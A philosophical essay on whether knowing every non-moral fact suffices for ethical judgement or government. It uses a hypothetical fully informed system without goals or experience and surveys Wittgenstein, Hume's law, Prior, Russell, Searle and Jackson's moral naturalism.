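# Whether Knowing All the Facts Is Enough for Ethical Judgement and Government

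## The thought experiment: a system that knows everything and wants nothing

Moral philosophers ask whether knowing all the facts is enough for ethical judgement, and political theorists ask whether a ruler who knew everything would therefore rule well or have any right to rule. A common way to study both questions is to imagine a mind or machine that has complete information but lacks everything else human judges have, and ask what it could still do. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a short version of this thought experiment in November 1929, in a talk to the Heretics, a Cambridge society.

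In *Lecture on Ethics*, Wittgenstein (1965) asked his listeners to suppose that one of them was omniscient and knew every movement of every body in the world, living or dead, and every state of mind that any human being has ever had. Suppose this person wrote it all down in a big book. Wittgenstein claimed that the book would describe the world completely, yet contain no ethical judgement and nothing that logically implied one.

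Wittgenstein accepted that a complete description of Cambridgeshire would include which road is the right one to Granchester (his spelling), and that a complete description of its people would include who plays tennis well. He did not count these as ethical judgements because they concern only relative value, which is being good for a stated purpose or by a stated standard. "The right road to Granchester" means only the road that gets a traveller there soonest, and a good runner is one who covers a certain number of miles in a certain number of minutes. In each case someone has already fixed the purpose or standard, and a careful speaker could say that the thing meets it without using "right" or "good". Wittgenstein held that ethics deals only with absolute value, which is being good or required whatever anyone's purposes are.

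Wittgenstein used two conversations to distinguish relative from absolute judgements of value. In the first, a man is told that he plays tennis badly, and he replies that he knows and does not want to play any better. His critic has to accept this. In the second, a man who has told an outrageous lie says that he knows he is behaving badly and does not want to behave any better, and his critic answers that he ought to want to. Whether indifference cancels the criticism is a good test of how people use the words, but not an infallible one. A guest who cares nothing for table manners still has bad manners, though few people think that etiquette binds absolutely. The test also leaves open whether anything makes the critic's answer to the liar true. Wittgenstein thought that no describable state of affairs could. He said that an absolutely right road would be one that everybody who saw it had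 to take, by logical necessity, or feel ashamed of not taking, and he called the idea of such a thing a chimera.

The starkest example in Wittgenstein's lecture is a murder. The book describes it fully, both physically and psychologically, and he held that this description is on the same level as a description of a falling stone. He expected the objection that the description would horrify people. It might, but their horror, and the rage of those who heard of the murder at the time, would be further facts about states of mind, on the same level as the rest. He also rejected Hamlet's claim that thinking makes things good or bad, because the book already includes everyone's thoughts and he could find no ethics in it.

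In 1929 the example rested on a theory of language, and how much it proves depends on that theory. *If there is any value that does have value* explains that Wittgenstein's earlier book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, treats a proposition as a picture of a possible fact. "Infidelity is wrong" pictures no arrangement of things in the world, so by that theory it states nothing. Wittgenstein still thought ethics more important than anything the book could contain. According to Lavazza (2025), in *Why to Read Wittgenstein's Lecture on Ethics*, he used the talk to correct readers of the *Tractatus*, above all the logical positivists of Vienna, who had concluded from it that ethics was of no great interest.

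But Wittgenstein soon gave up much of the theory. Baldwin's *Wittgenstein*, a review of G. E. Moore's notes on Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures of 1930 to 1933, reports that he came to think it "misleading" to call a proposition a picture. By 1933 he was treating "good" as a word like "game", which covers cases that resemble one another in various ways but share no single feature. In the same lectures, he asked whether the characteristics of an action are a symptom of its goodness or constitute it (Schroeder, 2020, *The Emergence of Wittgenstein's Views on Aesthetics in the 1933 Lectures*). If they constitute it, a book that lists every characteristic already includes the goodness. The big book is therefore more useful for posing the problem than for solving it.

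### Taking things away

Wittgenstein's omniscient writer is a person, one of the Heretics in the audience, who presumably prefers some things to others and minds having toothache. Those preferences don't matter to a question about what a book contains, but they matter a good deal to whether the writer could judge, act or govern. To see what the knowledge contributes by itself, we have to imagine the writer without them.

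The system knows every non-moral fact, meaning every fact that a speaker can state without saying that anything is good, bad, right, wrong or owed. The full list of these facts is the complete record. It is a non-moral fact that a certain woman in Leeds believes stealing is wrong, because reporting her belief takes no side on whether she is correct. The statutes of every country and the whole history of what moral philosophers have thought also count. Wittgenstein filled his book with all true propositions, and anyone who thinks "murder is wrong" is a true proposition will reply that it belongs there too. Limiting the record to non-moral facts avoids that dispute and leaves open whether moral conclusions follow from those facts.

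In this thought experiment, a system knows a fact if it represents the fact correctly, can state it on request and can draw conclusions from it. This definition leaves open whether knowing facts in this way could convey what pain is like to a system that has never felt it. Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a colour scientist confined to a black-and-white room, raises a similar doubt.

The thought experiment can begin by removing the system's moral premises, which are starting assumptions such as that one ought to relieve suffering. Hume's law is the thesis that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. The system knows exactly who accepts a moral premise and what they will do because of it, but does not accept it itself. People are often in that position towards a particular moral code. An anthropologist may be able to predict which marriages a village will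 condemn without being inclined to condemn any of them, but she still has her own goals and feelings.

A goal is a state of a system that ranks outcomes and guides the system's behaviour. By this definition even a thermostat has a minimal goal, since its setting ranks twenty degrees above seventeen and it switches the boiler to match, though hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold. More elaborate goals might also exist without feeling. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, sees no reason to deny plans and intentions to philosophical zombies, beings that work just as humans do but have no experience. A pocket calculator, by contrast, returns a sum when someone presses the keys but ranks nothing. The imagined system can answer questions in the same way and still count as wanting nothing.

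Experience means conscious feeling or perception. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers uses the standard definition that a state is conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Experience and goals can each occur without the other. Shepherd imagines a piece of cultured brain tissue that has grown something like a visual cortex, with light-sensitive cups to stimulate it. The tissue has vivid and varied visual experiences but does nothing with them, and in his judgement it has no more interests than a plant. Human cases are less clear. Chalmers mentions anhedonia, a syndrome associated with major depression, which many describe as a loss of pleasure and some as mainly a loss of motivation. One can imagine a person who had lost all motivation, who saw and heard and felt the sun but preferred nothing to anything else. The visual case is a safer example, because it is doubtful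 that such a person could be in real pain without wanting it to stop.

Chalmers argues that experience can also exist without pleasure or pain. His example is a "philosophical Vulcan", a being that consciously perceives, thinks and acts but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. The name comes from *Star Trek*, although the Vulcans in the series have ordinary emotions that they have learned to control, and every few years they have a bout of wild ones. A philosophical Vulcan may want to advance science or help its neighbours, but it takes no satisfaction in succeeding. Chalmers knows of no human who fits the description. The person he finds closest to meeting half of it is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of pleasant experiences. Chalmers uses the Vulcan to ask whether such a being would matter morally, and he thinks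 that killing one to save an hour's drive would be monstrous. The case is also useful for the separate question of whether a being can make moral judgements.

Some philosophers doubt that a Vulcan could want anything. On one theory of desire, wanting a thing requires feeling pleasure or satisfaction at getting it, or at the prospect of getting it, so a being without such feelings has no desires. Kant seems to have thought something similar. In a lecture passage that Chalmers quotes, Kant imagines rational beings with powers of knowing as great as one likes but no pleasure or displeasure, and concludes that "everything would be the same to them". These beings are very close to a system that knows everything and wants nothing, except that their lack of desire follows from their lack of feeling and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

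Chalmers replies that people are moved to do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites neuroscience that assigns "wanting" and "liking" to different brain systems, each of which can operate without the other. This is decent evidence that wanting can sometimes occur without liking, but weaker evidence that a creature that has never liked anything could want something. Chalmers argues only that he sees no reason in principle why such a creature couldn't.

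Part of the disagreement is about words. Shepherd quotes David DeGrazia, who imagines angels that do what is right simply because it is right and feel nothing about it, and who wonders whether "values" and "aims" are apt terms for what such angels have. If a goal is whatever ranks outcomes and steers behaviour, the angels have goals, and so does the Vulcan. DeGrazia's complaint is that they do not care, emotionally, whether they reach them. This definition of a goal doesn't require caring, since even a thermostat meets it, so anyone who thinks good judgement requires caring will want more than goals in this sense.

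If the system also lacks experience, it may not be able to know anything. Shepherd reports an argument by Declan Smithies that thinking requires consciousness. Smithies holds that a state can play a role in reasoning only if whoever has it can access it by introspection, which itself requires consciousness. If he is right, a system without experience would only store information. Shepherd is unconvinced. He points to evidence that humans have unconscious beliefs that support inferences, and he thinks a system without experience could have a capacity that serves the same function as introspection in people. The definition of knowing given above follows Shepherd. On Smithies's view, the system could not know right from wrong because it could not know anything.

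With these things gone, what is left is the fully informed system. It knows every non-moral fact, and it has neither goals nor experience.

### Four senses of "suffice"

Suppose the system's record covers a famine. It includes the stock in every grain store, the weight of every child, the day each family will run out of food, and what each family believes about who should eat first. Someone who asks whether these facts are enough might be asking any of four things.

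They might be asking whether the facts entail the answer. If the facts do entail it, anyone who accepted them all but denied that, say, the youngest should eat first would be contradicting himself. Entailment is a relation between statements, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading the record. Wittgenstein's claim about the big book is about entailment.

Or the question might be whether the facts let the system know the answer. If the facts entail the moral conclusion, a system that drew every valid inference would normally reach it, but it might not if understanding "wrong" takes feelings that the system lacks. Even if the facts don't entail the conclusion, the system might still know it. Some philosophers think that people know basic moral truths by reflection, much as they know truths of arithmetic, without deriving them from observed facts, and perhaps a system with no feelings could do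 the same.

A system might know who should eat first and still not distribute the grain. Wittgenstein's example of a liar shows the same gap in a person, since the liar admits that he is behaving badly and carries on. Whether the facts, or moral knowledge gained from them, would lead the system to act is therefore a separate question, and it is especially hard to see why a system with no goals would act.

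Suppose the system did begin to send out the grain. The families might agree that it had made no mistake and still object that nobody had asked it to decide. A doctor may know which treatment would help a patient and still have no right to give it against the patient's will. People can disagree about whether distributing food is like treating a patient, but that disagreement is about what entitles anyone to decide for others, and more facts about calories will not obviously help resolve it.

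The answers may differ from one sense to the next. Someone may hold that the facts entail who should eat first and that the system would see this, but that it would never act on it. Someone else may think the record entails nothing about right and wrong but still want the system to manage the grain, using a moral premise taken from the families, because it would make fewer errors than a committee. The things the system lacks also affect different senses. The lack of a moral premise mainly threatens entailment, and the lack of a goal mainly threatens action. The lack of experience may threaten knowledge, action or both, depending on what feeling contributes to each. Even if the system had all three, it is not clear that the families would have to follow its decisions.

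## Whether an "ought" can be derived from facts alone

The claim that facts entail no ethical conclusion is much older than Wittgenstein's big book. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), remarked that every moral system he had met began in the ordinary way, with proofs that God exists or observations about human affairs. Then the author suddenly switched from "is" and "is not" to "ought" and "ought not". Hume thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, and he wanted authors to explain how they could deduce it from entirely different relations, which he said "seems altogether inconceivable".

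Philosophers long read Hume's passage as flatly denying that anyone can deduce an "ought" from facts alone. Alasdair MacIntyre questioned that reading in 1959, and others have since read the passage as a challenge that Hume thought he could meet. The wording fits both readings. Philosophers now call the flat denial Hume's law, and it may be true whether or not Hume held it.

Just before this passage, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder "in all lights" and look for the fact that makes it vicious. The reader will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, until he looks within himself and finds a feeling of disapproval. Hume adds that a person who calls an act vicious means only that he is so made as to feel blame when he contemplates it. Taken literally, that is a psychological fact, which Wittgenstein would have included in his book with all the others. This is a problem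 for Hume, because "this murder is vicious" would then follow from facts about the speaker. Few philosophers take him so literally, because two people who disagreed about a murder would each be describing himself correctly. But Hume's law still depends on what moral words mean.

### A proof with two models

Logicians show that premises do not entail a conclusion by describing a simplified situation, called a model, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose the premises are that Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars and has the money, and the conclusion is that Jones ought to pay. Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* uses models that suit this case. Each contains several possible worlds, or complete ways things might go, one of which is the actual world. The model specifies which factual sentences are true in each world and marks some worlds as ideal. "Jones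 ought to pay" is true in the model if Jones pays in every ideal world.

Two worlds are enough here. In both, Jones has promised to pay and has the money, but he pays in one and keeps the money in the other. The actual world is the one where he keeps it. We can build two models from these worlds that differ only in which world is ideal.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Jones promised to pay | true | true |
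| Jones has the money | true | true |
| Jones pays | false | false |
| Jones could pay | true | true |
| The ideal world | he pays | he keeps the money |
| Jones ought to pay | true | false |

In model B both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the premises do not entail the conclusion. Adding Smith's unpaid rent, the law of contract and the opinion of everyone in town that Jones ought to pay would not change this, because sentences that are not about which worlds are ideal can be true in both models. The same construction works for the complete record.

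One can accept this without thinking that keeping the money might really be right. But the proof assumes that we can change which worlds are ideal while leaving everything else the same. Someone who thinks that "Jones promised" partly means that Jones ought to pay will reject model B for the same reason he would reject a model containing a married bachelor. The proof does not rule out this view, because it treats "Jones promised" as a single unit and ignores what the words mean.

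### Prior's counterexample

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended the law when he was younger, but attacked it in *The autonomy of ethics* (1960) using only elementary logic. Charles Pigden (2025) reduces the attack to two short inferences in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by Russell.

Tea-drinking is common in England. If a statement is true, then "either that statement or another" is also true, whatever the other statement is. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

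Suppose instead that tea-drinking is not common in England, with the either-or statement as a second premise. The half about tea is false, so the other half must be true. It follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Prior asks whether the either-or statement is a moral one. If it is, the inference from the popularity of tea has a factual premise and a moral conclusion. If it is not, the inference that ends with the shooting has two non-moral premises and an undoubtedly moral conclusion. Either way, a moral conclusion follows validly from non-moral premises. The second inference is valid even though tea-drinking is in fact common in England, because an argument is valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false.

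Campbell Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that the dilemma works only if every statement is either moral or non-moral. A defender of the law can put mixed statements in a third class, but then has to say whether facts can entail them.

Prior's argument would give the fully informed system no guidance. The system could derive the either-or statement, and endless others like it, from the tea statistics. But to conclude from that statement that the shooting ought to happen, it would have to learn that the statistics were wrong. The counterexample does refute Hume's law as people usually state it, but most readers still suspect that the law was nearly right, and logicians have tried to find a version that is exactly right.

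### Repairing the law

Pigden first published his repair in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989). He points out that Prior's trick is not specific to morals. If tea-drinking is common in England, it also follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden relies on an old idea about logic, that a valid argument yields only what its premises already contain. As Russell reports his version, an expression cannot occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid inference unless it also occurs in the premises. It occurs vacuously if we can replace it with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the inference stays valid. In the inference from the popularity of tea, "ought to be shot" is vacuous, since we can replace it with "are hedgehogs". In the inference which concludes that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, it is not vacuous,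 but it also appears in a premise. The amended law is therefore that the conclusion of a valid argument can contain a non-vacuous "ought" only if a premise contains an "ought".

On this account the either-or statement is really moral as a premise but not as a conclusion, which looks a little too convenient. Pigden also has to deny that "ought" is a word of logic, because logical words are exempt from his rule. "Not", for example, can appear in a conclusion when no premise contains it: "tea is popular" entails "it is not the case that tea is not popular". Deontic logic, the branch that deals with obligation and permission, treats "ought" as a logical word, so Pigden has to deny that it is genuine logic. Gerhard Schurz, who accepts deontic logic, applied the replacement test to whatever comes inside the "ought". The either-or conclusion would still follow if its claim about New Zealanders were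 that they ought to be "praised pampered and preserved". Russell objects that Schurz needs a list of moral words before he can begin, and that the two sides often disagree about which words belong on it.

Russell's own approach returns to models like those used for Jones. She calls a sentence normative if, in at least one model, it is true but could be made false just by changing which worlds are ideal. Her version of Hume's law is that a set of premises that is not normative never entails a normative conclusion, except when the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion whichever worlds are ideal.

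The proof assumes that the truth of the premises does not depend on which worlds are ideal, and that the exception does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and changing which worlds are ideal in some way makes the conclusion false. The premises are still true after the change, so they do not entail the conclusion.

Prior's either-or statement counts as normative because its truth depends on the ideal worlds in a model where the English drink little tea. But when tea is popular, the statement is true whatever the ideal worlds are, so the inference from the popularity of tea falls under the exception. The law does not apply to the inference that ends with the shooting, because its premises are normative when taken together. An earlier version, which Russell wrote with Greg Restall, counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it was true, changing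 the ideals could make it false. That left the either-or statement unclassified, and Peter Vranas complained that the law then did not cover whether facts entail such statements.

In 1964 George Mavrodes raised a harder case, using the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Jones cannot pay, then it is not the case that he ought to. The premise is a fact, and the conclusion seems to be about duty. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, used a related inference, from "A is necessary" to "A is obligatory", to argue that Hume's law is false. Russell accepts such inferences but puts them under her exception, because if there is no possible world where Jones pays, no choice of ideal worlds can include one where he does.

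A complete record of the facts does entail something about duty. If it shows that no lorry can reach a starving village before Friday, then nobody has a duty to get one there on Thursday. But this only rules out duties to do the impossible (and makes the inevitable obligatory in a trivial sense that requires no action from anyone). Where someone could either send the lorry or not, we can choose ideal worlds that give either verdict, and the record entails neither.

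Russell's exception is so broad that no valid argument could count against her law. If premises are true whatever the ideal worlds are, so is any conclusion they entail, which is what the exception requires. She therefore needs a good reason for the exception apart from saving the law. Her reason is that several other barriers that hardly anyone disputes need the same exception. *How to Prove Hume's Law* and her later book, *Barriers to entailment* (2023), prove them all together.

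One of these barriers is between particular and general claims. Pigden illustrates it with the Cambridge spies. Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia, and in a model that contains no other spies, "all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true. It becomes false when we add Blunt and Cairncross, who stayed in Britain, although the facts about Burgess and Maclean haven't changed. There are similar barriers between the past and the future, and between how things are and how they must be.

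Another barrier involves words such as "I" and "here". Russell adapts David Lewis's example of two gods who know every truth that can be stated without such words. They know that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither can deduce which god he is. The exception applies here too. From "all gods live on mountains", each god can deduce "if I am a god, I live on a mountain".

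Pigden calls Russell's book brilliant, although she criticises his own repair. *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024) is a long critical notice of the book. Pigden concludes that Hume's law does not support the view that moral claims are neither true nor false. Particular claims do not entail general ones, but nobody concludes from this that general claims lack truth values. Some philosophers doubt that claims about the future are true or false yet, but for other reasons.

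### Bridges from fact to "ought"

The proofs leave room for arguments that depend on the meanings of particular words. In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from the meaning of "promise". His argument has five steps:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars".
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
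4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle gets from the words to the promise by adding ordinary facts, such as that Jones was speaking English and was not acting in a play. He takes the step from promise to obligation to be true by definition, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. The last two steps hold if other things are equal, that is, if Smith has not released Jones from the promise and Jones does not need the five dollars for something more urgent. Deciding what is more urgent may require a moral judgement, but Searle could settle for the conclusion that Jones ought to pay, other things being equal.

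The serious difficulty is with the word "promised". It may mean that Jones did something that counts as taking on an obligation under the rules of a practice in his society. That is a fact, but it implies only that, according to those rules, Jones ought to pay. Under an eighteenth-century code of honour, a gentleman who received a challenge was obliged to fight, and a historian can report this without thinking that the gentleman ought to have fought. To drop the words "according to those rules", we need another premise, that people ought to do what the rules of promising require. The English philosopher R. M. Hare replied to Searle that this premise is a moral principle that looks like a definition.

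Searle thought that anyone who uses the word "promise" literally has already accepted the rule. That is plausible for Jones, who used the word to bind himself, but a system that only reports what Jones did has not accepted it. If "promised" implies an "ought", then "Jones promised" is not a non-moral fact, and the complete record contains only Jones's words and the rules his neighbours use to interpret them. The gap is then between Searle's first two steps. Russell's theorem can't settle this dispute, because a logician who sides with Searle can exclude any model in which promisers have no duty to pay, and the derivation then falls under Russell's exception.

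Other arguments from "is" to "ought" use words for things or people with a function. One of Prior's examples runs from "he is a sea-captain" to "he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do". This is valid but vacuous by Pigden's test, since it is equally valid to infer that he has eaten whatever all sea-captains have eaten. Concluding that he ought to do something in particular requires another premise about what sea-captains ought to do.

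MacIntyre's example is better. If a watch keeps very bad time and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it is a bad watch. No further premise seems necessary, because knowing what a watch is includes knowing what it is for. Similarly, we might say that a captain's job is to bring ship and cargo safely into port, and derive many duties from that. But these conclusions concern only relative value. The captain of a slave ship may be excellent by the standards of his trade, but he ought not to be sailing it. MacIntyre thought that a tradition going back to Aristotle had regarded "human being" as a functional term like "watch", so that an argument of this form could reach conclusions about how to live. It is much less clear that people have a function than that watches do.

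Philippa Foot tried to base the argument on what people want instead of on a function. She argued that an injury is bad for a man because hands and eyes play a part in so many activities that any man who wants anything needs them. She thought everyone needs courage and temperance in much the same way. The record includes the fact that everyone wants something. Her argument gives a timid man a reason to become braver, but it is harder to extend to justice, since a thief may get more of what he wants by stealing. It does not apply to a being that wants nothing, such as the fully informed system.

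Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "brave" and "rude" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate. Suppose a man breaks a boy's fingers to amuse himself. It seems to follow that he is cruel, and if he is cruel, he has done something bad. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, used "cruel" to argue that fact and value are entangled. A parent who calls a teacher very cruel has criticised him, without needing to add that he is a bad teacher. But a historian may use the same word to explain why a king's subjects rebelled, and there it seems to be part of a factual explanation.

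Hare answered by separating the descriptive part of "cruel" from the evaluative part. The descriptive part would be something like "causing suffering willingly or with indifference", and the evaluative part would condemn acts of that kind. The facts about the broken fingers entail only the description, and a torturer who is proud of his work can accept it while rejecting the condemnation.

John McDowell doubted that anyone can always make this separation. He thought that an outsider who did not share, or at least imagine sharing, the concern behind a thick term might be unable to tell which new cases it covered. An ordinary outsider could not work out from a list of physical features whether it is cruel to tell a dying man the truth or to keep a tiger in a large park. But the system knows how every speaker would apply the word to every case, so it could sort acts into cruel and not cruel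 by predicting what they would say. Prediction would not settle cases where competent speakers disagree, and it would not commit the system to condemning anything.

If McDowell is right that the parts are inseparable, "the king was cruel" is not a purely factual sentence, so the complete record leaves it out. The record would then omit much of what historians write, though it would still include everything the king did and everything his subjects felt. McDowell's view also doesn't let anyone derive an "ought" from non-moral premises. Putnam also argued that the sharp division between fact and value had depended on the logical positivists' theory that scientific statements reduce to reports of observation, a theory most philosophers have given up. That is a good objection to the positivists, but Russell's proof does not use their theory.

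### What the law leaves open

"This is water" does not logically entail "this is H2O". People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing its chemical composition, and anyone who denied that it was H2O would have been wrong about chemistry without contradicting himself. Still, nothing could be water without being H2O, and if a glass contains H2O, it is not a further fact that it contains water. So the lack of a logical entailment between two sentences does not show that they describe different kinds of thing.

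In *Logic and the autonomy of ethics*, Pigden distinguishes the logical thesis from two others often confused with it. The first is that no moral word means the same as any word for a natural property. The second is that moral judgements, if true, must correspond to special non-natural properties. Hume's law entails neither. A post on the Secular Frontier blog, *Charles Pidgen on the So-Called “Naturalistic Fallacy” in Meta-Ethics*, compares moral words with "species". No one can deduce a conclusion about species from premises that never mention them, but biologists have not inferred that species are something beyond the natural world. Hume's law is therefore compatible with moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts.

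*Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* argues that the important thesis in Hume's dictum is that ethical facts never hold wholly in virtue of non-ethical ones, which is not a matter of logic. This claim is much stronger than Hume's law, and work with models cannot establish it. Many philosophers also accept that two situations alike in every non-moral respect must be alike morally. If they are right, the facts about the famine fix who ought to eat first, even though a person could accept all those facts and deny the conclusion without contradicting himself. As Pigden notes, a statement of the form "if the facts are like this, then this ought to be done" might be necessarily true without being a truth of logic.

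The fully informed system would need statements of that form to get from its record to a verdict. Its record includes the fact that water is H2O, because chemists discovered this by experiment. But a claim that being right is the same thing as, say, producing the most happiness is a claim about what is right, so it is not one of the non-moral facts. The system would have to find out in some other way whether it is true.

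## Whether the complete record would already contain the moral facts

The fully informed system could reach a moral verdict most simply if its record already contained the verdict under another description. Moral naturalists think something like this is possible. Frank Jackson, the philosopher who invented Mary the colour scientist, gave an influential argument for it in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*. *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction* divides the argument into two steps. Jackson first tries to show that moral properties are descriptive properties, meaning that someone could pick them out without using moral words. He then offers a method for identifying which descriptive properties they are.

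### Jackson's argument that rightness is a descriptive property

Jackson starts from supervenience, the widely accepted principle that acts alike in every non-moral respect must be alike morally. In a simple world where the only non-moral features of an act are whether it breaks a promise and whether it saves a life, there are four kinds of act. Supervenience implies that either every act of a given kind is right or none is. If the only acts that aren't right are those that break a promise without saving a life, then "right" applies to exactly the same acts as "breaks no promise or saves a life", a phrase with no moral words in it.

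Real acts have far more features, including their relations to everything else in the universe, but the reasoning is the same. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. For every possible right act, there is a complete non-moral description. Call these descriptions D1, D2 and so on.
2. Every right act fits the long description "D1 or D2 or …".
3. No other act fits it. An act that did would be exactly like some right act in every non-moral respect without being right, which supervenience rules out.
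4. So "right" and the long description apply to the same acts in every possible world.
5. If two terms apply to the same things in every possible world, they name the same property.
6. So rightness is the property that the long description names.

Most critics attack the fifth claim. Every triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and vice versa. Yet having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different properties, since only the first concerns lengths. Jackson replies that they are a single property with two descriptions, and worries that any other answer would give us absurdly many properties. His opponents answer that they need only some of these pairs to be distinct. Suikkanen thinks trading intuitions about triangles leads to a stalemate. Properties can have properties of their own, as redness has the property of being a colour, so he suggests asking whether the two supposed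 properties share all of theirs. He concludes that Jackson must either defend a controversial theory of what properties are or assume what he set out to prove.

Jackson stated supervenience as a claim about whole worlds, that any two with the same non-moral facts also have the same moral facts. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that this is too weak for Jackson's argument. It seems to allow a world that contains two acts exactly alike in every non-moral respect, one right and one wrong, as long as every world just like it also contains one of each. No non-moral description would then separate the right act from the wrong one. A stronger principle, that acts alike in every non-moral respect must be morally alike, would rule this out, but Williamson finds it more doubtful. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen go further and reject supervenience, at least in its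 strongest sense. They think that moral principles hold with a weaker kind of necessity, so a world could match ours in every natural fact and still differ morally.

Even if Jackson's argument succeeds, it helps the system very little. In the simple world, there are sixteen ways to choose which of the four kinds of act are right. The argument shows that rightness is one of the sixteen resulting properties, but not which one. To write out the long description, the system would already have to know which acts are right.

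### Finding the property from the use of the word

For his second step, Jackson turns to what people believe about right and wrong. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) call these beliefs together folk morality and sort them into three groups. Some link non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as the belief that killing is typically wrong. Others connect moral terms with each other, such as the belief that doing what is best is always permissible. The rest connect moral opinions with behaviour, such as the belief that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Jackson and Pettit think moral words get their meaning from their place in this network of beliefs.

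A small example shows how the method removes the moral words. Suppose folk morality contained only three beliefs: killing is typically wrong, nothing wrong is permissible, and people tend to avoid what they think wrong. Put X for "wrong" and Y for "permissible". We can then say that there are two properties, X and Y, such that killings typically have X, nothing with X has Y, and people tend to avoid acts that they think have X. To be wrong is to have the property that fits X's place. For the full version, let T stand for everything in folk morality, with a variable in place of each moral word and x₁ in place of "right". The definition is then:

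*y* is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that *y* has x₁ and T(x₁, …, xₙ).

No moral word appears after "if and only if" in the definition. The fully informed system knows how everyone uses "right" and what non-moral features every act has, so it could search for the properties that fit. This doesn't conflict with Hume's law, because the definition depends on what "right" means and is not a truth of logic.

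Jackson and Pettit support their account by pointing to how philosophers argue about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics say that it would sometimes approve of punishing the innocent, that it never allows people to do less than the best, and that nobody could live by it. These complaints correspond to the three groups of beliefs. Jackson and Pettit think utilitarians would have nothing left to prove if they could convince everyone that each complaint was mistaken.

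The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that no definition of this sort could work. He gave what philosophers call the open question argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Anyone who understands the question "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" knows the answer. But someone can understand "It is pleasant, but is it good?" and still reasonably wonder about the answer. Moore inferred that "good" does not mean "pleasant", and he expected the same result for every other natural property.

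*Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) quotes Jackson's reply, which compares ethics with arithmetic. We can sensibly doubt the result of a long addition even though the figures determine it, and a correct definition of "right" might be just as hard to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives Stephen Finlay's reply. If "good" has one correct definition, endless others are wrong, so we should expect Moore's question to be open for nearly every definition we try. These replies weaken Moore's argument considerably, though they don't supply the correct definition.

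A more serious problem is that several properties might fit. Williamson points out that if folk morality is loose enough that some set of properties is sure to satisfy it, other sets may satisfy it too. In the example above, either a utilitarian property or a Kantian one could take the place of "wrong". Jackson and Pettit hope that further debate will narrow the choice, and they base their definitions on mature folk morality, the theory on which people would eventually converge. But they admit that people might never converge. In that case some people would mean different things by "right", and some of their disagreements would be only verbal.

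The system could presumably predict where debate would lead, but the outcome would depend on how people conducted it. Ten years of patient argument would produce different opinions from ten years of propaganda. Jackson and Pettit describe maturing as removing inconsistencies and dropping attitudes that "we rightly realize need to be jettisoned". The system could find the inconsistencies and every attitude that rests on a factual mistake. If people still disagreed after correcting both, the system would need a further standard for which attitudes they would be right to drop. Anyone who proposed a non-moral standard would face Moore's question again.

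### Goodness as something to discover

Other naturalists hold that moral properties are natural properties, even though moral words do not mean the same as any non-moral description. Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink developed this position in the 1980s, and it is called Cornell realism after the university where all three worked or studied. Brink pointed out that Moore had assumed two terms name the same property only if they mean the same. "Water" and "H2O" are a counterexample, since chemists who understood the word "water" still had to discover that water was H2O. Whether something pleasant is good might be an open question in the same way, until somebody finds out what goodness is.

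Boyd's favourite comparison for goodness is health. Nobody can see health as directly as they see that an apple is red, and no single arrangement of the body constitutes it, since an alien could be healthy with a body nothing like ours. People recognise health by its usual causes, such as food and clean water, and by its usual effects, such as energy and long life. Cornell realists think that people can recognise goodness in the same way, by what contributes to it, such as pleasure and honesty, and by what typically results from it, such as human flourishing and political peace.

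Gilbert Harman argued that nobody needs moral facts to explain people's moral opinions, because facts about their psychology are enough. Scientists, he said, do need facts about electrons to explain what they observe. Sturgeon replied that Hitler's evil character helps explain what he did, and therefore helps explain why people judge him evil. If evil is a natural feature of a person's character, this is an ordinary causal explanation.

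Cornell realists do not expect anyone to define "good" in non-moral words, because too many different arrangements can constitute goodness. The complete record therefore leaves out the sentence "honesty is good", since nobody can state that fact without a moral word. But the record includes everything that honesty consists of, causes and is caused by. Similarly, a record of every molecule in every patient might never contain the word "healthy", but a good enough reasoner could still notice what the healthy patients had in common.

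The reasoner would need a way to tell which pattern the word "good" names. Cornell realists hold that a moral word names whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, just as "water" names H2O because H2O is what people have been drinking, washing in and talking about. The reasoner knows the whole causal history of the word "good", so on this theory it could identify the property the word names.

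### Moral Twin Earth

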